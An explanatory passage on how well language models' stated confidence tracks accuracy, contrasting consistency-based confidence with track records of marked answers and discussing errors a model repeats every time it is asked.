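Yax and colleagues compare confidence that tracks accuracy to the knowledge an outside observer might have. An observer who has marked many of a model's arithmetic answers knows which kinds of problem it gets wrong, but learns little about how well it answers medical questions. The percentages Lin and colleagues used to train GPT-3 were this kind of track record. Consistency, by contrast, is available on any question because it depends only on the model's own probabilities, and it is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when the model is usually right.

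### Errors a model makes every time

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives the same answer to each question every time it is asked, and gets 80 right. If its stated confidence depends only on this consistency, it will give all 100 answers the same number. Training can teach it to state 80%, which would be perfectly calibrated on these questions but would not distinguish the 20 errors from the right answers. In a new subject where only half of its consistent answers are right, it would still state 80% and be overconfident by 30 points.

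Asking again doesn't help, because the model repeats the mistake. Marked answers to similar questions can help, and Cacioli's follow-up may be an example. It used low confidence targets wherever the model kept failing. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, but only to 0.616 on exam questions unlike the training data.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors by itself, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiments don't establish this in general, since the models were small and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning might have exposed a contradiction in some of their mistakes.

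People have the same difficulty. Someone who believes that New York is farther north than Rome can give that answer ten times with equal confidence and not discover the mistake until they look at a map.
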